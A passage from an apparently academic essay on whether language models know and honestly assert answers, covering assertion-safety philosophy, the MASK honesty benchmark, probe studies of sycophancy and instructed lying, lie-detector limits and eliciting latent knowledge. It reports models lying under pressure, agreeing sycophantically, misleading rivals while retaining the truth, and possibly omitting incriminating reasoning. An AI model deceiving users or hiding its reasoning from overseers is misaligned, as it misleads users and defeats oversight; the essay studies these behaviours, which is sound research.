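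Some philosophers think we call someone a knower to signal that inquiry can stop. This view also favours testing the assertion, since a user shouldn't stop at an answer that could easily have been wrong. Hilary Kornblith, by contrast, thinks the concept of knowledge mainly serves to explain behaviour, including that of animals, which know things but don't recommend informants to each other. On his view, the relevant information is whatever guides behaviour, so the flight an agent books may be better evidence of what it knows than the answer it prints.

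Craig's account therefore gives users a good reason to care about assertion safety. It doesn't establish that a model without assertion safety lacks knowledge, because the developed concept of knowledge also applies to people who would make poor informants.

### Pelling's rule

Pelling (2013), in *Assertion and safety*, applies the safety condition directly to speech. On his account, an assertion is proper only if it is made safely, which depends on whether the speaker could easily have asserted something false in a similar case. Pynn (2013), in *Assertibility and Sensitivity*, gives a fuller version of the rule, on which a speaker should assert p on a certain basis only if she could not easily have falsely asserted something similar to p on a similar basis.

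One of Pelling's arguments concerns lotteries. Suppose a woman tells a friend that his ticket has lost, and her only evidence is the odds. Her assertion seems improper even if the ticket did lose. Pelling's rule can explain this, because she could have said the same thing on the same basis about any ticket, including the winning one.

Pelling's rule also works for speakers with no relevant beliefs. Pynn describes someone who has no idea how many stars there are, picks a number at random, asserts that there are exactly that many, and happens to be right. Pynn's own rule is that people should assert only what they believe and would not believe if it were false. He points out that without the belief requirement, his rule would allow the guess, because the speaker doesn't believe the number is right and still wouldn't if it were wrong. Pelling's rule rejects the guess without mentioning belief,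 because the speaker could just as easily have picked a wrong number. This makes it convenient for judging a model's answers when nobody has established whether the model has beliefs.

Pelling's rule is stricter than assertion safety tested on one question. A model that answers questions about capitals by naming each country's best-known city can satisfy assertion safety on the question about Germany. But it will also say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is a false assertion of a similar proposition on a similar basis. Under Pelling's rule, its answer about Germany is therefore improper if the user could easily have asked about Australia.

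Pynn doubts that safety explains everything about proper assertion. In his example, Donna sees that a bedroom has red walls and tells her mother so over the phone. That assertion is proper, but she shouldn't add that the walls aren't white with red lights shining on them unless she has checked the bulbs. If such trick lighting is far-fetched, both assertions are safe, so safety doesn't explain the difference. Pynn also thinks his own rule explains better than safety does why an assertion can become improper once someone mentions a possible error. Pelling's rule can still be correct despite both objections if it is only one of several conditions on proper assertion.

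A more basic challenge is that the rule for assertions might follow from a rule for beliefs. Ball's *Deriving the Norm of Assertion* examines Frank Hindriks's argument that it does. On this argument, to assert something is to express a belief. In situations of normal trust, people should express only beliefs they have, and they should believe only what they know, so they should assert only what they know. If this argument worked, it would suggest that the speaker's belief is the basic thing to test.

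Ball objects that the argument uses "should" in two senses. The duty to be sincere is moral, while the standard for belief is epistemic, and a person could meet the first without meeting the second. One of his suggested repairs starts from the hearer's duty to believe only what she knows. Speakers should not undermine that duty, and a hearer can learn something by being told it only if the speaker knows it. An example by Jennifer Lackey makes this last premise controversial.

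### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Stella teaches fourth grade and believes in creationism because of her religious faith. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against creationism, and she thinks a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence best supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it.

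In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) argues from cases like Stella's, which she calls selfless assertions, that speakers need not know what they assert. In these cases, the speaker lacks the belief for reasons unrelated to evidence, but asserts the claim because she is aware that the evidence strongly supports it. Stella's assertion is proper under Lackey's own rule because it would be reasonable for Stella to believe what she says. Milić (2016) reports in *Against selfless assertions* that Pelling and Pritchard also consider such assertions proper, but because the assertions are safe.

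Lackey first used selfless assertions in 1999 to argue that hearers can learn from a speaker who lacks knowledge. Stella's pupils can come to know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, even though she doesn't know it. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's later book, contrasts the dominant "belief view", on which speakers use words to pass on their beliefs, with Lackey's "statement view", on which hearers form their beliefs by understanding and accepting the words themselves.

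Stella's belief is false and therefore can't be safe, but her assertion is safe. A passenger who knows the way but says "left" when she means "right" has a safe belief and makes an unsafe assertion. Safe belief and safe assertion can therefore each occur without the other, just as a correct state and a correct answer did in the experiment with ten apples.

The safety of Stella's assertion depends on how her pupils might word the question. She would answer "What does the evidence show?" from the textbook, but "Where did people really come from?" might prompt an answer from her faith. If a pupil could easily have used the second wording, her assertion is less safe than it looks. It is safe only if her sense of duty keeps her to the textbook for every wording that pupils are likely to use.

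Not everyone accepts the example. In experiments by John Turri, most people who read such stories thought the speaker believed what she said, even when the story stated that she did not. In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben replies that Lackey is free to stipulate what Stella believes, however unusual she might be. He adds the case of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe his life will be miserable. Bruno knows this belief comes from his illness, looks at the evidence and tells his wife he has a happy future ahead.

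Tebben argues that such speakers do know what they assert, because knowledge requires commitment to a claim's truth, not belief in it. This wouldn't settle whether a model has knowledge when its answers change with the wording of the question. If answering committed the model to its answer, it would be committed to Berlin under one wording and Hamburg under another.

Other philosophers think something is wrong with Stella's assertion. If she added "but I don't believe it", she would sound absurd, which suggests that people who assert something normally present themselves as believing it. Gaszczyk (2019) argues in *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?* that young pupils could feel cheated if they discovered that their teachers didn't believe what they taught.

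Turri has also suggested that Stella speaks for the community of science educators, which does know that humans evolved. This fits language models quite well, since a model that answers "Berlin" may be passing on what the people who wrote its training texts knew, whether or not the model knows it too. For Lackey's purposes, it is enough that hearers can learn from a speaker who doesn't know.

### Lookup tables, liars and listeners

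If assertion safety were enough for knowledge, a lookup table would know the capital of Germany. The table could list every likely wording of the question with "Berlin" beside it, so its answer would always be right. Pelling's broader rule doesn't exclude such a table, because the table gives no answer to questions it doesn't list and so makes no false assertions about other capitals.

The best reply, as with representation safety, is that safety is only one requirement for knowledge. Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and sources of information, which people can learn from, also supports this reply. People can learn a tree's age by counting its rings, but the tree doesn't know its age. The lookup table can likewise be useful without knowing anything.

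The bribed witness is a harder problem. She knows who the thief is but never gives the right answer, so assertion safety isn't necessary for knowledge either. A defender could count only sincere assertions. But an assertion is sincere only if the speaker believes it, so we would have to find out what she believes before we could test what she says.

Craig's account treats honesty and the likelihood of being right as separate features of an informant. This helps explain why we credit the witness with knowledge, since she could give the right answer but won't. It doesn't help with a model that prints Hamburg under one wording. To classify that failure, we would have to know whether the model had the right answer and failed to give it or didn't have it at all, and assertion safety was supposed to let us avoid that question.

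The witness case therefore seems to be a decisive counterexample to assertion safety as a general condition on what a speaker knows. Assertion safety may still be the right condition on testimony. Pelling presents his account as using safety for something other than explaining knowledge.

Testimony matters because of what it does for the hearer. Suppose a user believes whatever the model answers, so that when she asks a question with wording q, she comes to believe the model's assertion a(q). Her belief is safe if a(q) is correct for every wording she could easily have used. This is the definition of assertion safety with Q limited to those wordings, so the model's assertion is safe exactly when the belief of a user who trusts it is safe in the ordinary sense.

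This grounds assertion safety in the theory of knowledge without requiring the model to believe anything. It also makes safety depend on who the user is and how she uses the model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 18 of 20 wordings, and the two it gets wrong are in legal jargon. A user who would never write that way can form a safe belief from the model's answer, but a lawyer's belief based on the same answer may not be safe.

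The lawyer could avoid false beliefs by asking the question in three of the 20 wordings and believing an answer only if all three agree. Only two wordings produce errors, so at least one of the three answers would be correct, and any answer they all agreed on would be true. If the answers disagreed, she would form no belief.

### Requiring both or judging them separately

One compromise is to say that a model knows an answer only if both its hidden state and its assertion are safe. This is a cautious standard for high-stakes uses.

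However, requiring both conditions would wrongly imply that the bribed witness doesn't know who the thief is. Both conditions could also hold without being connected. A model might encode Berlin in a part of its state that no later layer reads, and print "Berlin" because it is Germany's best-known city. Anyone who requires both conditions would also need to require that the answer depend on the encoded information.

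A better compromise is to judge the speaker's knowledge and testimony separately. She has knowledge only if her belief is safe, and her testimony is good only if her assertion is safe. This gives the natural verdict in all three cases. The bribed witness knows who the thief is but gives bad testimony, and so does the passenger who knows the way but says "left" by mistake. Stella lacks knowledge, on the usual view that knowledge requires belief, but her testimony is good.

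For a model, the two judgements also need different evidence. Anyone who can send it paraphrases of a question and check the answers can begin to assess its testimony. Assessing its knowledge also requires evidence about its hidden states and whether they amount to beliefs. The drawback of this position is that establishing whether a model knows something no longer settles whether to trust its answers, but the witness example shows that this is already true of people.

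### Knowing relative to a way of asking

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that to explain what someone does, we have to specify both what information they have and the conditions under which they can access it. In their example, Jack can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H when someone asks him, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is his neighbour in 23-H.

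They do this with an "access table", in which each row pairs a condition with the information available to the person under it. A condition is a situation in which the person has to choose what to do, such as answering a particular question. An access table for the model Fierro and colleagues describe would look like this.

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Completing "The capital of Germany is" | The capital is Berlin |
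| Completing "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" | The capital is Hamburg |

Access tables record differences that an average would hide. Elga and Rayo describe an eyewitness who confidently picks bearded men from line-ups but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a man without a beard. A second eyewitness does the opposite. Both are confused about the beard, but they would send the police after different people. Similarly, two models could each answer 10 of 20 wordings correctly, and so have the same score for assertion safety, but fail on entirely different wordings and mislead different users.

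One could go further than Elga and Rayo and say that knowledge itself is relative to a condition, so that the model would know Germany's capital relative to the first wording but not the second. Elga and Rayo use "information" for false claims as well as true ones. They think it is appropriate to ascribe a belief when the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it, and they reject the idea that someone believes whatever she can access under at least one condition. They note that David Lewis tentatively accepted a more generous rule for knowledge, on which a person knows something if any compartment of her mind knows it. On Lewis's rule, one wording that works might be enough for the model to know the capital.

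The usefulness of relative knowledge depends on how broad the conditions are. If every wording has its own row, the table merely lists test results. Every correct answer is then automatically safe relative to its row if the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. Elga and Rayo want conditions narrow enough to capture differences in behaviour but broad enough to describe that behaviour systematically.

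Such conditions exist for some errors. For example, a model may reliably say what a band did but be unable to name the band that did it. Each direction of questioning could then be one row covering many wordings, and a researcher could test safety within the row. If a model's errors follow no such pattern, relativising knowledge doesn't help, because no general way of asking reliably produces the right answer.

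In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) replace the single claim in each row with a credence function, which assigns a degree of confidence to every possibility. For a language model, a researcher could record the answer margin instead. A margin slightly positive under one wording and slightly negative under the other would indicate a weak preference in both cases, whereas the table above makes the model look equally certain of two different cities.

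### A user who sees only the probe

Suppose a user types a question and sees only the answer that a probe, chosen in advance, finds in the model's hidden state. The probe gives Berlin under every wording she might easily use, though the model prints Hamburg under some of them. She also knows that the probe has worked well on other questions about capitals. The three positions agree on whether the user knows the answer, even though they disagree on whether the model does.

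| Position | Does the model know? | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| Require both kinds of safety | No | Yes |
| Judge knowledge and testimony separately | Possibly, if the hidden state counts as a belief | Yes |
| Relativise knowledge to a way of asking | Only relative to ways of asking that reliably produce Berlin | Yes, when she asks through the probe |

The user knows because her belief comes from the probe's reading, r(h(q)), and that reading could not easily have been wrong. Representation safety makes her belief safe, just as assertion safety makes the belief of someone who trusts the printed answer safe. She counts as knowing even on the view that requires both kinds of safety, provided that she would also say "Berlin" if asked.

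A probe gives the researcher access to information in the model, but it doesn't add a row to the model's own access table. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can put a card through a slot without difficulty, but can't report the slot's angle or turn the card to match it. She has access to the information for one action and not for the others. When a researcher applies a probe, the model doesn't do anything with the information, so probing isn't an action for which the model has access.

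The user's knowledge therefore doesn't imply that the model knows anything. If the probe reads an entry that no later layer uses, she can learn that the capital is Berlin from a model that doesn't believe it. If the probe reads 3 and 5 from the state and adds them, she can learn the sum from a model that never calculated it. In both cases, the model is what Craig calls a source of information, not an informant.

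One could also treat the model and the probe as a single system whose assertion is whatever the probe displays. The assertion safety of that system is the same as the representation safety of the model. A researcher who wants to know whether a user's belief is safe should therefore test the output the user relies on. If someone replaced the probe with one that gave Hamburg under a wording the user might easily have used, her belief would no longer be safe, even though the model had not changed.

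## What a mismatch between state and answer says about honesty

Someone who relies on a model's answer needs it to be right, and may also want the model to be honest. A model is honest if it asserts what it believes, and accurate if what it believes is true. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the capital is Canberra but says Sydney, it is dishonest. A model that believes the capital is Sydney but says Canberra is just as dishonest, even though the user gets the right answer.

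To judge whether a mismatch is dishonest, we have to know why the answer differed from the state. By the definition above, a model that encodes Berlin and prints Hamburg looks dishonest, provided that the encoded answer is its belief. So does a passenger who says "left" while pointing right, since she also asserts something she doesn't believe, but nobody would accuse her of lying.

### Measuring honesty from outputs alone

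*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately without looking inside the models. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the claim, for example by assigning it a role where the truth is inconvenient.

To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the claim three times in a neutral prompt. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, B. A judge model identifies what the pressured reply asserts, S. The reply is honest if S matches B and a lie if S contradicts B. If the reply avoids the question, or the model has no consistent belief, the case counts as neither. The researchers skip the belief questions for about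 a quarter of the examples, because the prompt states the relevant facts.

The table gives the results for five of the models as percentages. "Lies in ten runs" is the share of examples on which the model lied at least once when given the same pressure prompt ten times.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Lies in ten runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
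| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), but the share of examples without a lie fell (−0.60). Part of that fall comes from the scoring. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lie rate but was honest in only 13.9 percent of cases. In the rest, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and it disappeared when they scored ten runs per example.

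Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning avoided lying in 95.3 percent of cases, compared with 72.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 56.9 percent for GPT-4.5 Preview. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models and found that most still fit the old trend, while two were far more honest than that trend predicts.

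SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9 percent, up from 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5. Neither figure is comparable with Grok 2's 63 percent, because SpaceXAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The card doesn't separate the effect of the new rule from any real improvement.

### When the model has no stable belief

Unstable answers can make a model look either more or less honest than it is. A model that contradicts itself in the neutral prompts can't be counted as lying, so its score improves. Scale Labs acknowledges this and says roughly 25 to 35 percent of replies are evasive or lack a belief. The forum post *smarter models lie less* argues that the leaderboard should report the share of honest replies instead.

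The opposite error arises because the three direct belief questions have the same wording. Repeating them shows whether the answer varies at random, but not whether it would change if the question were reworded. A pressure prompt differs from the neutral one in many ways besides the pressure. If the model changes its answer because of these other differences, MASK still records a lie. The two related questions reduce this risk but don't remove it, since they are about something slightly different.

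How much this instability matters depends on the lie rate. In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1's result for the original wording differed from its majority result on 9.1 percent of TruthfulQA questions. That much instability couldn't explain GPT-4o's 44.5 percent lie rate on MASK, but it could explain much of a rate below 5 percent. MASK's questions may be easier, though, so answers to them may be more stable. A useful control would keep the pressure prompt's setting and length and remove only the reason to lie.

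The drawback of a stricter test of belief is that it turns some apparent lies into cases of "no belief", which raises the usual score. One public implementation of MASK had too strict a test, according to the replication's author, and its maintainers fixed it after a user noticed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is more open about the uncertainty. It adds a second score that covers only the cases where the testers could identify what the model knows, and it describes failures as "inconsistent with knowledge" where MASK calls them lies.

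### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

Before MASK, researchers had asked whether disagreements between probes and outputs were lies. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were already old models, on three sets of questions with two possible answers. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model's output gave to the right answer and the probability that a linear probe gave to it. They then sorted the disagreements into three types:

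- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions, with one unsure where the other is confidently right.

Liu and colleagues illustrate a disagreement with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" a 0.9 chance of being incorrect. This would count as "deception", which they put in quotation marks because they weren't claiming that the models intended to deceive.

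The table shows the accuracy of the model's output and, after the slash, that of the probe.

| Model | BoolQ (general questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 61.8 / 62.9 | 76.1 / 78.8 | 51.1 / 63.5 |
| GPT-J | 61.8 / 62.5 | 84.1 / 88.6 | 50.4 / 71.0 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two were rarely both confident when they disagreed. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. A suitably weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5 percent, better than either alone. That would be surprising if the probe were simply detecting a truth that the model concealed, because including the model's output would then not improve accuracy.

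Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Unlike the models, the probes had also learned from many labelled examples. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. In a talk also titled *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper (2023) concluded that a better-performing probe probably doesn't mean the model knows the truth and says something else. He thinks the probe and the model's output are different ways of making predictions, and that the probe's extra training explains most of the gap between them.

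That conclusion is reasonable for average accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the state and the answer disagree in any particular case. The study also used one prompt template per experiment, and Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts would change the CREAK results in particular. A model that is right about half the time on true-or-false claims may simply favour one label.

Later work makes that explanation more plausible. Villuri and colleagues' model always answered YES, so a confident probe could contradict it on every invalid item, and those errors would be counted as "deception" even though they have nothing to do with deceiving anyone. The probe's confidence can also mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues built datasets in which truth was inversely related to some other property, and found that many existing lie-detection probes strongly tracked whether the model was following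 instructions, or how likely its response was.

### What the wrong answers follow

A better way to diagnose a mismatch is to check what the changes in a model's answers depend on. If the hidden state stays right but harmless rewording produces errors in no consistent direction, the readout is probably faulty. If the state stays right but the errors follow an incentive or the user's stated opinion, they may be dishonest.

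Suppose two models each answer 100 three-option questions correctly in their original wording. Each question has two wrong options, X and Y. Researchers then reword the questions, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user says which answer she believes. For both models, a probe fixed in advance finds the right answer at least 95 times out of 100 in every condition. The table shows how often each model picks X or Y.

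| Prompt (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 10 X, 10 Y | 2 X, 2 Y |
| The user thinks the answer is X | 11 X, 11 Y | 44 X, 2 Y |
| The user thinks the answer is Y | 10 X, 11 Y | 2 X, 43 Y |

Model A makes about 20 errors whatever the user believes, split evenly between X and Y. These errors come from its sensitivity to wording. Model B's answers change little under harmless rewording, but it makes about 40 more errors when the user states an opinion, nearly all of which agree with the user. A test that compared only one original answer with one pressured answer would count 22 lies for model A and 46 for model B. Subtracting the errors under harmless rewording leaves 2 for model A and 42 for model B.

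Reversing the user's opinion shows whether the model's errors follow that opinion, since a readout fault can also favor one answer consistently. The model that always answered YES made all its errors in the same direction, but it would still have answered YES to a user who preferred NO. Mentioning Hamburg may also raise the score for "Hamburg" whether or not the user endorses it. A researcher can check this by having the user mention Hamburg only to reject it, or endorse it without naming it.

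If the probe's reading moves to X along with model B's answer, the model may have come to believe X, in which case its false answer is sincere. Such a change of belief can be reasonable, because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim new evidence.

However, a reversed probe reading doesn't prove that the model's belief has changed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two probes gave contradictory readings of instructed Llama-3.1-8B under one version of the system prompt. A probe refitted on honest answers under that version had an AUC of 0.080 when the model dealt with a rival, while a probe fixed earlier on another version had an AUC of 0.986 on the same trials. Both had been perfect on the honest answers. A researcher should therefore test a probe trained on both honest and dishonest contexts before concluding that the answer encoded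 in the state has changed.

### Hidden states when the user is wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user rather than answer accurately. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied it in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model four-option science questions, with and without a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the sentence and wrongly with it.

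To find where the opinion took effect, they copied the last token's hidden state from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. As a control, they changed the correct letter without adding an opinion, by swapping the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. Copying the state then had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore entered the state several layers before the model settled on an answer.

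The researchers traced the user's opinion to a small set of early attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between word positions. Probes on these heads could detect the user's answer but mostly not the right one. Later heads, which retrieve the answer, encoded the right answer unless the user gave an opinion, in which case they encoded the user's answer. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions. Mostly the same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so repetition of a name can't fully explain the effect.

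These results suggest that the user's opinion redirects the model's search for an answer, rather than making it withhold a right answer it has already found. They fit a sincere error better than a lie, but they don't establish that the error was sincere, because the probes read the output of individual heads and the right answer may have remained elsewhere in the state. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer and promoted a different one. That looks more like overriding an answer the model already had, though it could be a change of mind.

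*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines models that reason before answering. Probes on the hidden states at the ends of sentences predicted how strongly a model leaned towards the right answer or the user's wrong one, explaining 48 to 74 percent of the variation in the models with reported figures. The paper suggests that the model is probably suppressing the right answer. But the probes could predict the lean equally well if the model had become less sure of the right answer, so the prediction alone doesn't show whether the model was being dishonest or had been persuaded.

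Newer commercial models may switch from a correct answer to a user's wrong one far less often. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 did so in 0.04 percent of cases on an internal benchmark.

### Hidden states when a model is told to lie

Telling a model to lie removes the doubt about what prompted its false answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements true or false, using system prompts that told them to be truthful, told them to deceive, or gave neither instruction. On simple affirmative statements, the instruction to deceive lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 97 to 10 percent, but Mistral-7B's only from 96 to 92. A model's failure to lie on request may therefore reflect poor instruction-following as much as honesty.

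Linear probes could predict the model's answer under all three prompts. Long and colleagues infer that the factual information survives and that later layers switch the answer. The probes don't settle this, because the researchers trained a separate one for each prompt to predict the model's output. When a model nearly always reverses the truth, a probe for its output and a probe for the truth draw the same boundary with opposite labels. In another analysis, the researchers found the largest changes in Llama's internal features at around layers 10 to 15 of 32, which is hard to reconcile with a switch confined to the last layers. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also reports that Llama-3.1-8B had partly formed its lie about Australia's capital in intermediate layers before it began its reply.

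*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the clearest evidence that a model's hidden states can retain the truth when its answer is false. In a game with allies and rivals, a version of Gemma-2-9B rewarded for misleading rivals gave them false answers on every test trial, yet probes trained on both ally and rival trials ranked the true answers perfectly. The game's prompt states the truth, so the probes may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The paper claims only that the truth is decodable, not that the model believes or uses it.

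### The objection from intent

Even a perfect reading of the model's belief would not show that it was lying. Ren and colleagues define lying as asserting something other than one's belief "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe" what one asserts. They designed their examples so that a false reply could plausibly mislead someone, but did not check whether the model intended to mislead.

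*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why this gap matters. A stick insect deceives predators without doing anything. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A sycophantic model could be like the dog, having learned in training that agreement earns approval, without representing what the user will come to believe.

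A false answer may also be part of a role-play rather than a lie. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but added descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as a lie, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all but Gemma rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

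One could avoid the question of intent by looking only for cases where a model says something it believes to be false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a practical rule of this kind, counting a reply as a lie if the model has instructions to deceive and gives a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Smith and colleagues think this approach is useful but limited, because it assumes that the model's belief stays the same from one prompt to the next. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They suspect that the prompt had changed its belief about its own identity.

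The objection is a sound reason not to call a mismatch a lie, but the mismatch can still be harmful. A developer can train a model out of sycophancy without deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

### Evidence that would support a charge of lying

To say that a model lied, we need evidence that it still held the true belief when it gave the false answer. The hidden state can provide part of that evidence if a suitable probe can still detect the true answer there and edits to the state show that the model uses this information. The model's behaviour in the same conversation can provide more, as when an agent says that Hamburg is Germany's capital but still books the flight to Berlin.

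Investigators would also have to show that the false answer depended on its expected effect on the listener. Smith and colleagues suggest watching how the dog behaves when its owner is clearly sceptical, and a similar test works for a model. Researchers could tell the model that the user already knows the right answer, or that a false answer would no longer help it reach its goal. If the model gives the false answer only when it could fool the user and help reach that goal, simple habit is a less likely explanation. The tests should also include rewordings that keep the meaning the same, so that researchers don't mistake a change caused by wording for a response to the incentive.

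Written reasoning can be more direct evidence of dishonesty. When a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, the answer is usually easy to label as dishonest. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence of honesty, because models don't always write down the considerations that shape their answers, and a more capable model might learn to leave out the incriminating ones.

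Asking the model afterwards can help to rule out role-play. After GPT-4o replied under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, using a question meant to take it out of its role. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6 percent of cases. An admission shows that the model can recognise the falsehood once the pressure is gone, but not that it was trying to deceive anyone at the time. In an example from Smith and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B was told to reply with a single letter to a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon. It gave a wrong answer, then undid the deception by explaining, without being asked, that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

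Interventions on hidden states are harder to interpret. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing Llama-3.3-70B's states in an "honesty" direction raised its share of honest MASK replies from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. The model could evidently produce many of the honest answers it had not been giving. But the push might have worked by weakening an intention to deceive or by making the model drop the role it was playing.

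Automated lie detectors can't yet replace this kind of investigation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a probe trained to detect sycophantic replies when a user suggests a wrong answer. Without retraining, the probe still ranked replies fairly well when users only challenged the model's answer (AUC of about 0.8), but its accuracy at the original threshold was only about 51 percent.

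## What a mismatch means for eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers can test a lie detector only on questions whose answers they know, but it would be most useful on questions that nobody can check. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about such questions. Latent knowledge is information a model has about the world that its answers don't reliably reflect.

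### The vault and the reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the vault camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos they like.

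Some actions lead to a video that looks fine even though the diamond is missing. For example, a thief might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the video after such a theft, it has probably inferred what the thief did, since the theft explains the video. But people watching the video can't see what the thief did.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

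- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training on simple cases does not favor the direct translator. If people label a few cases wrongly, the human simulator even fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

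One remedy is to train on harder cases, such as staged thefts that fool everyone watching but that the person who staged them can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could then simulate a more careful person, one who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understands. They want a method that works whatever the predictor is like inside, so one possible failure is enough for them to reject a method. Their argument does not show that training usually produces a human simulator.

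### What representation safety adds

The problem assumes that the predictor contains an answer worth reporting. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge but do not formally define it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation helps the model do its task well. Representation safety makes "robustly" more precise by requiring a researcher to specify which nearby cases count and in how many of them the encoded answer must be right.

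The robustness of the hidden state also determines how much a better reporter could achieve. A better reporter could correct a language model's wrong answer if the hidden state encodes Berlin under every wording of the question. But if the state encodes Berlin under one wording and Hamburg under another, even a perfect reporter would give a different answer for each wording.

But measuring representation safety requires knowing the right answer, and ELK is about questions whose answers nobody knows. On those questions, a researcher can only check whether the readout gives the same answer under every wording, and a readout that gave the same wrong answer each time would pass that check.

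### Why rewording can't separate the two reporters

Suppose a probe gives the same answer to twenty wordings of a question that nobody can check. The objection about probes for common belief applies here too. Rewording a question changes neither the true answer nor what a careful person would believe, so a probe for truth and a probe for human opinion would both give steady answers. Steady answers are therefore no evidence that the probe has found what the model takes to be true rather than human opinion.

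The claim about careful people is the weak point, because people sometimes answer differently when a question is reworded. A probe that simulated hasty people might do the same, and a paraphrase test could catch it. But a probe trained on careful people's labels is more likely to copy their considered judgements, which should be steady. More paraphrases wouldn't catch this probe, since it would pass those too.

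Rewording still helps reject probes that follow surface features, such as sentence length. The table shows which tests can separate truth from human opinion.

| Test | Probe for truth | Probe for human opinion | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question when the diamond is safe | "safe" every time | "safe" every time | No |
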